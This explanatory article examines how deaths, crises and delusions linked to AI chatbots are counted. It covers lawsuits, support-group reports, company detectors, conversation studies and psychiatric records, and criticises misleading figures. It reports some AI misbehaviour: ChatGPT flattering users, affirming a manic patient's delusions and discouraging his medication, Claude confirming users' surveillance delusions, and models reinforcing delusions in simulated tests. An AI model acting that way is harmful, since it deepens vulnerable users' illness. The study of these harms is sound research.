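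The monitor is better suited to measuring news coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a paper based on its data, sorts the records into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. Duplicate records distort these shares less than they distort a count of cases, because repeated reports of the same case are additional coverage.

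### Reporters' and lawyers' totals

In November 2025, The New York Times reported a tally of nearly 50 crises, nine hospitalisations and three deaths. The tally did not include every known linked death, because families had by then sued OpenAI over five suicides. The Raines sued in August, and four more families sued on 6 November.

Lawsuits include names and dates, which make duplicates easier to spot, but no court publishes a running total of the deaths alleged in them. According to the Wikipedia list, 12 of its 41 deaths had led to a lawsuit. OpenAI was sued over ten of them, Character.AI over one (Setzer's), and Google over the death of a man who had long exchanges with its Gemini chatbot. Ten of the 12 deaths were suicides. The other two were those of the woman who had a seizure in Seattle and one of the men killed at Florida State University.

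Twelve is a minimum. Character.AI settled with several families besides Setzer's in January 2026, and the San Francisco proceeding against OpenAI had grown to 33 suits by December. But not all 33 are over a death, and the widow in the Florida State case sued in federal court, so her suit is not among them. To get a reliable figure, someone would have to read every complaint and list the dead by name.

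A total also depends on whether it covers only pending suits or all suits ever filed. Garcia's case left the count of pending suits when it settled but remains in the count of all suits filed. A newspaper comparing this year's pending suits with last year's cumulative total could report a fall even though more families had sued.

### The Human Line Project and King's College London

The Human Line Project's totals are harder to check because the people in them are mostly anonymous. The support group had recorded 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations when the Guardian quoted it in March 2026. A few months later, researchers at King's College London published *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of reports from the group's website. It found four suicides and 39 hospital admissions.

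The two sets of figures do not cover the same submissions, so they do not show that the researchers confirmed only four of the 15 suicides. The group's total includes all the cases it had collected by March 2026. The researchers received only responses sent through an online form between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. The group may have learned of other deaths before the form opened, after the cut-off, or through members and journalists. The quoted totals do not show how many cases arrived by each route.

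The researchers also discarded 52 of the 237 responses they started with, because they were blank, duplicates or too short on detail. Of the 237, 137 came from people describing their own experience and 100 from relatives, partners, friends and others. The remaining 185 comprised 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand reports. A bereaved parent who wrote only a line or two could have been among those left out, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the figure of 15. It doesn't verify the four either, since the researchers had no contact details and could not check records.

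The four suicides should be counted against the 90 second-hand reports rather than all 185, because nobody can report their own death on a web form. That gives 4.4% instead of 2.2%. Neither figure is the risk of suicide among chatbot users, or even among users with delusions, because everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm.

#### How far the raters agreed

Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each report and decided what it described. They agreed about suicide in every report and about delusions in 70.8% of reports. A third rater settled the disagreements.

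Simple agreement makes raters look better than they are, because two people choosing at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For delusions, the raters agreed 70.8% of the time and kappa was 0.52, which implies that they would have agreed about 39% of the time by chance. They therefore achieved roughly half of the possible improvement on chance.

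Morrin and colleagues call this level of agreement moderate and suggest that short accounts written after the event often don't show how firmly someone held a belief. The study's headline finding is that 102 of 185 reports (55.1%) described delusions. Trained readers disagreed on that judgement in almost three reports out of ten, so another team could have reached a noticeably different number from the same texts.

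#### A question missing from the form

The study puts the share of people with a previous psychiatric diagnosis at 32.4%, but this figure combines two very different groups of reports. An earlier diagnosis appears in 54.7% of first-hand reports and 8.9% of second-hand ones. The overall figure therefore doesn't show that the other two thirds had been well before they used a chatbot.

Most of that gap probably comes from the questionnaire. According to a note under the study's results, the form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the eight second-hand reports that mention one were unprompted. The overall figure adds those eight to 52 first-hand reports and divides by all 185. If earlier diagnoses had been as common among the 90 people in the second-hand group as in the first-hand group, about 49 of them would have had one, and the overall share would be about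 55%.

There is no way to know whether people who reported their own experience were like those whose cases were reported by others. Relatives may write in about more dramatic breakdowns, including some in people with no psychiatric history. The 54.7% figure can be defended only for people who reported their own experience, and there is no reliable figure for the rest.

The missing question may distort another result. Raters coded a suspected first episode of mental illness in 58.9% of second-hand reports but only 31.6% of first-hand ones. If a mother does not mention that her son had been ill before, raters are more likely to code his breakdown as a first episode. Someone arguing that chatbots make healthy people ill would most want to cite this item, but agreement on it was especially low, with a kappa of 0.35.

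Among the 86 reports with a usable date, most of the harms began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues suggest that growing use could explain this, but they also point to an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The pattern may also reflect the form's opening in August 2025, since people may be more likely to report something recent than something from two years earlier.

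The paper declares interests on both sides. The Human Line Project's chief executive is a co-author, and two of the King's researchers have OpenAI funding for other work. The paper presents the study as an early safety signal, a pattern of reports that justifies investigation but does not establish cause or frequency, and describes its sample that way from the first page.

### Thirty-five papers counted as cases

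Another kind of mistake changes what is being counted. In July 2026 the medical journal Cureus published *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review by Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026). The introduction says the review examines "35 clinical cases" in which chatbot use was associated with psychiatric symptoms or harmful health behaviour, while the abstract refers to 35 "reported instances".

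The review's main table has 35 rows, numbered Case 1 to Case 35, but each row is a publication. Case 1 describes a patient, a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with a dead relative. Case 8 is a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students. Case 13 is a review of 36 cases reported in the press, and Case 18 is an opinion article. Case 32 is a study of 36,070 people using Woebot, a therapy chatbot, which found that their bond with it was comparable to that between patients and human therapists. Case 34 dates from 2005, long before today's kind of chatbot existed.

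Only five rows in the table are reports of a single patient. Three more are series, which cover three people with autism, 38 psychiatric patients, and a group whose chat logs were studied but whose size the table does not give. The five single patients and the first two series alone add up to 46 people. The figure of "35 clinical cases" is therefore too high as a count of case reports and too low as a count of patients.

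The methods section does describe the material accurately. Abesadze and colleagues explain that they included reviews and conceptual articles, sorted their sources by type of evidence, and did not treat speculative papers as equivalent to clinical reports. The table has a column for the type of evidence, and the results section refers to "35 studies". A careful reader can correct the mistake in a few minutes, but someone who reads only the abstract and introduction would think the paper covered 35 patients.

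Even a corrected count would need to be checked for duplicates. Case 5 is a 56-year-old man with persecutory delusions, and it ended in a homicide and suicide. These details match Soelberg, who was also 56. The autism series includes a 14-year-old who became attached to a chatbot and died by suicide, who may be Sewell Setzer. The press covered both cases heavily, so either could also be among the 36 press cases in Case 13.

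If Case 5 is Soelberg, his story is counted as two deaths on Wikipedia, one incident in the AI Incident Database, two records in the OECD's monitor and one numbered case in a medical journal. A careful compiler can merge these entries because the age, place and date are public. The Human Line Project rightly removed names and other identifying details from its reports before sending them to King's, to protect the people in them. As a result, no outsider can tell whether the four suicides in the study are also among the deaths in the lawsuits.

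## How companies estimate distress from conversations

A chatbot company holds the conversations of everyone who used its product in a given week, so it has the denominator that newspapers, support groups and registers lack. But staff could not read hundreds of millions of people's messages, so software has to pick out the ones that suggest distress. The signs are so rare that even a tiny error rate can change the estimate severalfold.

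### From messages to a number of people

A company first writes down what counts as a sign of distress. OpenAI calls these guides "taxonomies". Its mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania as well as milder signals, such as an isolated delusion. Its emotional reliance taxonomy has to distinguish people who simply like talking to ChatGPT from people who may be attached to it at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

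Engineers then build a detector, typically a language model that compares a message or a whole conversation with the taxonomy, and run it on real traffic. The detector flags messages or conversations, so the company needs another rule to decide which users to count. It might count anyone with a single flagged message that week, or only people with several. The company divides the number of flagged users by the number of users active that week to get a share, then multiplies that share by the number of weekly users to get a head count.

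The choice of definition alone can greatly change the estimate. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran one classifier on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. They counted 1,317 conversations (0.21%) as concerning mental health under a narrow definition, which required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem. They counted 30,394 (4.90%), or 23 times as many, under a broad definition that accepted any conversation touching on the subject.

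OpenAI published these estimates on 27 October 2025:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide: explicit indicators of planning or intent (users); explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

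OpenAI described the figures as an initial analysis and warned that they "may change materially" as its taxonomies, methods and users' behaviour change. It added that later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. A rise from 0.15% to 0.20% would therefore not necessarily mean that more users were suicidal.

OpenAI also noted that some users show more than one kind of sign, so the table could represent anywhere from 0.15% of weekly users, if the groups overlap completely, to 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all. On the day of the announcement, SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number of users with signs of suicidal planning at "about 1 million people" rather than 1.2 million.

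### False alarms and missed cases

In a footnote, OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, then 100 people in a million are ill. A test that is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike will find 99 of them, but it will also flag almost 10,000 healthy people. OpenAI says it has to "tolerate some false positives" to catch a useful share of the real cases.

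The share of users that a detector flags, *q*, is a mixture of true cases and false alarms. Let *p* be the true prevalence, *r* the recall (the share of true cases that the detector flags) and *f* the false-positive rate (the share of everyone else that it flags anyway). Then

*q* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*

and solving for the true prevalence gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

OpenAI gave no values of *f* or *r* with its estimates, so those in the next table are assumptions. In every row, *q* is 0.07%, the figure for psychosis or mania.

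| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed recall | True prevalence | People among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| 0.05% | 90% | about 0.02% | roughly 180,000 |
| 0.07% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 30% | about 0.20% | 1.6 million |

With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the detector would correctly leave 9,995 of every 10,000 users who show no real signs unflagged, yet about 70% of its flags would be false alarms. At a rate of 0.07%, false alarms would account for the whole figure. In the last row, the detector instead misses most true cases, which makes the problem look about a third of its real size.

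Detectors could realistically have low recall, because people hint, joke or write in slang, and some of the evidence may not be in any single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that one conversation may contain subtle signs of harmful intent, and a later one may contain a request that looks innocent without them. A detector that reads conversations one at a time would miss such a user.

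False positives distort estimates less for more common signs. Assuming a false-positive rate of 0.05% and recall of 90%, correcting for these errors lowers the suicide figure by about a quarter, from 0.15% to about 0.11%, or from 1.2 million people to roughly 890,000. The same correction lowers the psychosis figure by two thirds.

All these calculations assume that the published number is the raw share of users the detector flagged. OpenAI does not say whether it corrected the number for the detector's errors. If it did, applying the formula would correct it twice.

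#### How a good message detector can miscount people

False alarms can matter more when a company counts users instead of messages. If a million users each send 50 messages a week and a detector flags 0.01% of the messages, as OpenAI's did for psychosis and mania, it flags 5,000. Suppose that 4,500 of these are real signs from 200 very unwell people, and the other 500 are mistakes, each involving a different person who is not one of the 200. A rule that counts anyone with at least one flagged message would then count 700 users. Mistakes would account for 10% of the flagged messages but about 71% of the users counted.

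The detector is then right for 90% of the messages it flags. But it has flagged 700 people, or 0.07% of users, and only 200 of them (29%) are true cases. This happens because people who are true cases each send many flagged messages but count only once, while every error adds another person. Requiring several flagged messages per person would remove most of the errors but would miss people who mention suicide or a delusion only once. OpenAI did not explain in its October post which rule it used.

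#### Error rates that somebody measured

McBain and colleagues measured their classifier's errors. Two people read 370 randomly chosen conversations, and a third settled the 22 on which they disagreed. The classifier caught 87% of the conversations these readers judged to be about mental health and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that were about mental health, was 67%.

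That precision was possible because the subject came up in roughly one in ten of the sampled conversations. If the same classifier were used to detect something present in only 0.07% of conversations, about 1% of its flags would be correct. If 0.07% is the raw share of users that OpenAI's detector flagged, its false-positive rate must be far lower than this classifier's, because that share includes any false positives.

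Measured error rates also apply only to the definition tested. The published rates imply that McBain and colleagues' classifier flagged about 14% of the 370 conversations, nearly three times the 4.90% that met the broad definition in the full collection. The test's yes-or-no label was probably not the same as the broad definition, so researchers cannot safely use its 5% false-positive rate to correct the 4.90% figure. If that rate did apply, false positives could account for the entire 4.90%.

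### What a flagged conversation can show

Even a classifier that detected signs of distress perfectly would not diagnose anyone. A novelist may write a suicidal character's lines, a nurse may ask about a patient's delusions, and a person who reports being followed may really have a stalker. McBain and colleagues' narrow definition excludes fiction by requiring a real person, but a classifier must usually judge from the text alone whether someone is real. To diagnose psychosis, clinicians examine the patient, ask how long the symptoms have lasted and rule out causes such as drugs.

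Checking a detector against people's actual health requires information from outside the chat. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) combines 187,093 conversations with their 766 users' answers to the PHQ-8, a standard depression questionnaire. Of those users, 195 scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for probable depression. They had a median of 101 conversations, against 106 for the rest, so the number of conversations would have been a poor guide to who was depressed. But the PHQ-8 omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts, so researchers could not use it to test a detector of suicidal planning.

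A sign of distress is also not evidence of the chatbot's effect, since the 0.15% includes people who were already suicidal when they opened ChatGPT. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice and called a crisis line counts the same as someone who got worse because of its reply. Separating these cases would require information on how people were before they started using ChatGPT, how they fared afterwards and how similar people fared without a chatbot.

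The shares also don't measure how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health. The remaining 8% can't be applied to the 560,000 users to conclude that 45,000 people a week receive bad replies, because the test conversations are deliberately hard. In the system card for GPT-5.1, a technical document released with the model, OpenAI describes such tests as closer to a "worst case", usually very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models.

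#### Comparison with the general population

OpenAI's shares are small compared with those from ordinary surveys, which measure distress differently. The US government's annual household survey finds that roughly 5% of adults seriously considered suicide in the past year, more than 30 times OpenAI's 0.15%. That survey covers a year rather than a week, asks every respondent directly, and counts serious thoughts as well as planning. OpenAI could count only people who raised the subject explicitly with ChatGPT.

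A hypothetical example shows how the two figures could be consistent. Suppose 5% of users have serious suicidal thoughts during a year, each in four separate weeks. In an average week, about 0.38% of users would have such thoughts. If two in five of them told ChatGPT, the weekly share would be about 0.15%, even if the chatbot had no effect. Under other assumptions, the same share could mean that the chatbot increases or reduces suicidal thoughts, so the comparison cannot show whether ChatGPT's users are more or less suicidal than other people.

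The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia, one of several psychotic illnesses, affects about one person in 300, nearly five times OpenAI's 0.07%. Many people with schizophrenia have no acute symptoms in a given week, and some of those who do will not be using ChatGPT. OpenAI's category, however, also includes mania, which occurs mainly in bipolar disorder. Comparing the two rates therefore gives no reason for either reassurance or alarm.

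#### From a week to a year

If 560,000 users were flagged for psychosis or mania in each of 52 weeks, there would be about 29 million flags in a year. Dividing that total by the average number of weeks in which each person is flagged gives the number of different people. An average of four weeks would mean 7.3 million people in a year, and 26 weeks would mean 1.1 million. OpenAI could estimate the average from its account records, but it did not include one in its October post.

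False alarms make a yearly total even less reliable. If the detector wrongly flagged a random 0.05% of users each week, it would wrongly flag about 2.6% at least once within a year. That would be more than 20 million of 800 million users, compared with roughly 180,000 true cases in an average week under the same assumptions. In practice the total would be lower because some of the same users would be wrongly flagged repeatedly. A horror writer, for example, might trigger the detector every week.

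### Anthropic and the University of Toronto

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, set out to measure what they call situational disempowerment rather than distress. A conversation disempowers a user if it leaves them with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's *potential* to disempower the user.

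The researchers took a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest, from "none" to "severe". It also graded conditions that might make harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability and attachment to Claude. Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, Opus looked for evidence that it had happened, such as a user regretting sending a message Claude had written.

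| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Evidence that beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Evidence that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Evidence of distorted value judgements | none found |

The similarity between the 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania is a coincidence. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, not users, and graded Claude's replies as well as what the user wrote. Their "severe" level includes cases in which Claude confirms a delusion and cases in which it gives made-up information to someone who is well. Some of the summaries are still close to what families have described. In one group of conversations, Claude repeatedly told users who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions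 were "CONFIRMED".

#### How well the classifier worked

Opus's grade was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. On a four-level scale, this is a lenient measure of agreement, because it counts grading a moderate case as severe as agreement, and the headline rates depend on the boundary between moderate and severe. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, so it discarded at least a tenth of them before Opus graded them.

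One of the paper's measures produced false alarms. It was meant to find users who treat Claude as an authority over them, but in a breakdown of 539 flagged conversations, the second most common pattern was users making Claude act as their subordinate. The measure also seems to have flagged some conversations in another group because of code comments such as "Problem solved, my master".

Sharma and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052% for distorted beliefs. The interval accounts for sampling error but not classifier mistakes, so the true uncertainty is wider. They regard the rates of actual harm as probable lower bounds, since someone who regrets acting on Claude's advice may never return to say so. That reasoning is sound for missed cases, but false positives could still push the measured rates above the true ones.

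#### Applying the rates to other chatbots

The results depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 40% of conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle did. A chatbot that people use mostly for personal matters could have a much higher overall rate even if it replied exactly as Claude does.

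Sharma and colleagues calculate that a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. This figure is not an estimate for Claude or ChatGPT. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites estimates of only 18 to 30 million Claude users, and ChatGPT users may talk about different things.

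The paper also reports that, among conversations users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. Users gave conversations with this level of potential a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations are not a random sample, and the researchers acknowledge that the kind of person giving feedback may have changed. The rise is therefore weaker evidence than the December rates, which come from a random sample of all consumer conversations.

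### Newer figures and outside checks

As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have replaced its October 2025 estimates. Its May 2026 update reported better responses in tests but gave no new figures for the share of users in distress. The company also described a new system that keeps short notes on earlier warning signs and uses them in later conversations. If OpenAI used these notes in a future estimate, its detector might find more cases, and the published share could rise even if no more users were in distress.

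In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of Reuters' coverage published by 凤凰网, says that teenagers used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average and that under 2% had sessions longer than three hours. The account doesn't say what share were in distress. Time spent is a poor substitute for that figure, because a teenager can discuss suicide in a short conversation or spend hours on homework.

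Former insiders and outside researchers have asked AI companies to disclose more. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, warning that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". OpenAI's October post partly fits that description because its subtitle advertises a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory replies. But the company also published percentages that were bound to produce headlines about a million suicidal users, which is hard to explain as public relations alone. Eric Lin, a psychiatrist at Stanford, told Mills Rodrigo that he wished for "more data transparency from the big model companies".

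Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute has asked how often OpenAI's systems fail to alert parents when they should, and then tested the alerts itself. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, without triggering an alert. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests had probably finished by then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. An alert system may use a different threshold from a detector that estimates prevalence, so the test does not show what share of real cases the detector behind the 0.15% figure catches.

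In spring 2026, Anthropic let outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each run a study on roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. They could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The studies covered how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them, but did not measure how many users are in crisis. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, which the company says makes classification errors "hard to catch". Some questions that had worked well on the public WildChat conversations produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

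The research organisation Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots to make its simulated users more realistic. In August 2026 it published tests of 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older ones such as GPT-4o. Many of the simulated users were difficult cases by design, so these percentages, like OpenAI's own test results, cannot be multiplied by OpenAI's 560,000. Transluce also released a dataset on real use and a template of its agreements with the companies, which other researchers could adapt.

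Governments can demand data from companies. Several US states have subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of user safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Investigators could ask for the detector's error rates but might not publish them. Mills Rodrigo notes that California's law on companion chatbots also calls for reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

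Clinicians could independently audit OpenAI's prevalence figures by reviewing a sample of users. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen users whom the detector had flagged would give a good estimate of its precision. To find out what it misses, they would also have to review users it had not flagged. If recall were 90% and the true prevalence 0.02%, they could expect about one missed case in every 45,000 unflagged users. If recall were 30% and the true prevalence 0.20%, they could expect one in about 700. A review of 5,000 unflagged users would probably distinguish between these two scenarios, but the clinicians would need permission to read private conversations, which Anthropic's pilot did not allow.

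## How clinical records and surveys produce counts

Psychiatric records have an advantage over a company's detector, because a clinician has met the person and made a diagnosis. But a chatbot appears in the record only if someone mentioned it and the clinician thought it worth writing down.

### The Danish records study

The first count from a large psychiatric service came from Denmark. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. They included every patient who had contact with the region's psychiatric services between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025.

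Software searched the patients' notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each, such as "chatpot" and "ChatGBT". The researchers had asked ChatGPT to suggest the misspellings. They did not search for other products by name or for "AI", so the search would have missed a note saying only that a patient talked to an AI all night.

Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read all the matching notes and settled disagreements by discussion. They were looking for chatbot use that "potentially contributes to psychopathology", so a note only had to be compatible with harm to count. Their instructions gave examples, such as a chatbot feeding a delusion or becoming the subject of one, helping someone with an eating disorder count calories, or answering questions about suicide methods.

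| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients with at least one contact | 53,974 |
| Clinical notes about them | 10,712,856 |
| Notes containing a search term | 181 |
| Patients with such a note | 126 |
| Patients with potentially harmful consequences | 38 |

Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38 patients, fewer than a third. Suicidality or self-harm was the main problem for six, and an eating disorder for five. The other 16 fell into seven categories, including mania, depression and anxiety, each with fewer than five patients.

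The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their illness, as a kind of talk therapy or for company. Another 20 examples involved practical tasks.

### Why 38 in 54,000 is not a rate of harm

Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, or about one patient in 1,400. This happens to match OpenAI's weekly share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the Danish number covers many kinds of harm over almost three years. Olsen and colleagues warn that their results do not show how often such harm occurs.

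Nobody knows how many of the 53,974 Danish patients used a chatbot. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. Those surveys covered the general public or chatbot users, and according to the study, few estimates exist for patients. If a quarter of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, that would be about 13,500 people, and 38 would be 0.28% of them.

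The other obstacle is that clinicians did not ask patients systematically. If they recorded only one harmful case in ten, the true number would be 380, or 2.8% of those hypothetical users. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, points out that even patients who admit to using a chatbot may not disclose what they told it. The count of 38 could also be too high, since some of these patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

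Dividing by the 126 patients with a matching note gives 30%, which is no better. Clinicians have more reason to record that a chatbot encouraged a delusion than that it helped with an everyday task, so these patients are not typical users.

A case report from London shows how uncertain a single counted case can be. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. ChatGPT affirmed his "spiritual awakening" and discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic. Even with part of the chat log, Shah and Morrin concluded that drugs were the more likely cause and that any contribution from the chatbot was speculative. The man would probably still have met the Danish criteria, because ChatGPT potentially contributed to his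 illness.

### How the press used the 54,000

Aarhus University's press release, *New research*, says near the top that the researchers screened the records of "nearly 54,000 patients" and found "several cases" of apparent harm. The number 38 appears only in a list of facts at the end. The release does warn that the study did not document a causal relationship.

Much of the coverage repeated the large number. Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots can reinforce delusions and mania* opens with an "analysis of over 54,000 patient records" and gives the number of harmed patients as "dozens". Neuroscience News' *Chatbots Can Worsen Delusions and Mania* also has "over 54,000", slightly more than the actual total, but includes the 38 in its key facts. The OECD monitor's summary refers to "a study of 54,000 Danish mental health patients" and omits the 38.

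Everything the study found out about chatbots came from 181 notes, and 99.8% of the 54,000 patients had no note containing any of the search terms. The 54,000 is a legitimate description of how widely the researchers searched, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence about the 38, and a reader could easily mistake it for the number of chatbot users the researchers followed.

Fortune's use of the total number of records distorted the findings most. Gioino (2026), in *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal*, reports that chatbots relieved loneliness in "only 32 documented cases out of the nearly 54,000 patient records". The article makes only the benefits look very rare, because it never gives the corresponding figure for harm, 38, which is the proper comparison. Relief from loneliness was also just one of the benefits counted in the 32, which included patients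 who used chatbots to learn about their illness or in place of talk therapy.

Dupré's Futurism article, *Chatbot Use Can Cause Mental Illness to Get Worse, Research Finds*, included more of the detail, including the 181 notes. But its headline makes a causal claim, and the article presents as a finding that the risks may be "severe or even fatal" for some. That phrase comes from the paper's introduction, where it refers to earlier reports, mostly from news media and online forums. The paper does not report that any of the 38 died.

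### A second hospital system

In October 2026, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee published a similar search, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026). It covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The researchers kept only patients who had both a note with an AI-related keyword and a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. After they discarded irrelevant matches, 73 people remained.

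Chatbot use had apparently worsened psychosis in 28 of the 73 people. Another 17 had used AI in neutral ways, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Adding this last group would have doubled the number of cases to 56.

The 28 are 0.013% of the patients, less than a fifth of the Danish 0.07%. Most of that gap comes from definitions, because the Danish study also counted harms such as disordered eating. The 11 Danish patients with delusions are 0.020% of all patients in that study, much closer to 0.013%. Both percentages are shares of people treated for any mental illness, so neither is the share of psychotic patients whom chatbots made worse.

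Bergson and colleagues write that their Vanderbilt figure "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07%, but the two small percentages describe groups too different for either to confirm the other. OpenAI's share is more than five times as large and refers to users in a single week, whereas the Vanderbilt share refers to patients over more than three years.

In the study, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users. Clinicians may ask new patients more questions, which could explain part of this difference, but if that were the whole explanation, neutral uses should also have come up more often in first episodes. Raters judged that the chatbot had amplified symptoms in 18 cases and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

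Bergson and colleagues also report that 24 of the 28 interactions entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattery, in May 2024. They caution that they cannot establish cause with this study design. The months after the release make up about 57% of the study period, and chatbot use and press attention both grew in that time, so most of the cases would probably have fallen in those months whatever the model was like.

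An earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, called AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon", and Dolan (2026) used a similar phrase in the headline *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*. The 28 cases support "real" in the sense that clinicians are seeing patients whose psychosis seems to worsen with chatbot use. But the records show only how often clinicians wrote about such cases, so they don't establish that the cases are rare.

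### Clinicians' own tallies

Some clinicians have given reporters counts from their own practice. The best known comes from Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco. *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* (Schechner and Jargon, 2025) reports that he had treated 12 hospitalised patients with "AI-induced psychosis", as well as three others. But Sakata told the same reporters that the technology "might not introduce the delusion" and that its role was to accept the delusion and reflect it.

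The twelve patients treated by the psychiatrist Sakata are good evidence that such cases reach hospitals. They do not show what share of admissions involve chatbots without the number of psychotic patients he treated in the same period. They also do not show a rise, although OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* says psychiatrists, "notably" Sakata, reported a "surge" with at least 12 hospitalisations.

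*Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots* summarizes a January 2026 article for which The New York Times spoke to more than 100 clinicians. According to the summary, more than 30 of them described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and many also mentioned benefits. This does not mean that 30% of all clinicians have seen an emergency, because clinicians with a striking case have more reason to talk to a reporter.

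Becker's Behavioral Health reports two of the individual tallies. A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of about 30 people she evaluated over violent felony charges in 2025. This count at least has a denominator, but people facing such charges are a very unusual group. A psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated. Some of these seven may be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt records study.

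Surveys of clinicians start from a defined group, but they can have a low response rate. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports an April 2026 survey. The association invited a random sample of more than 22,000 psychologists, and 1,242 completed the survey, which it gives as a response rate of 6.3%. Psychologists who had seen chatbot problems may have been more willing to answer.

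Among respondents whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 15% said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions, and 41% said that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap* wrongly reported the first figure as 15% of all respondents. If only half of the respondents had patients who had such conversations, the correct share would be 7.5%. Both percentages are shares of psychologists, not patients, and a psychologist could have answered yes because of one patient in their whole caseload.

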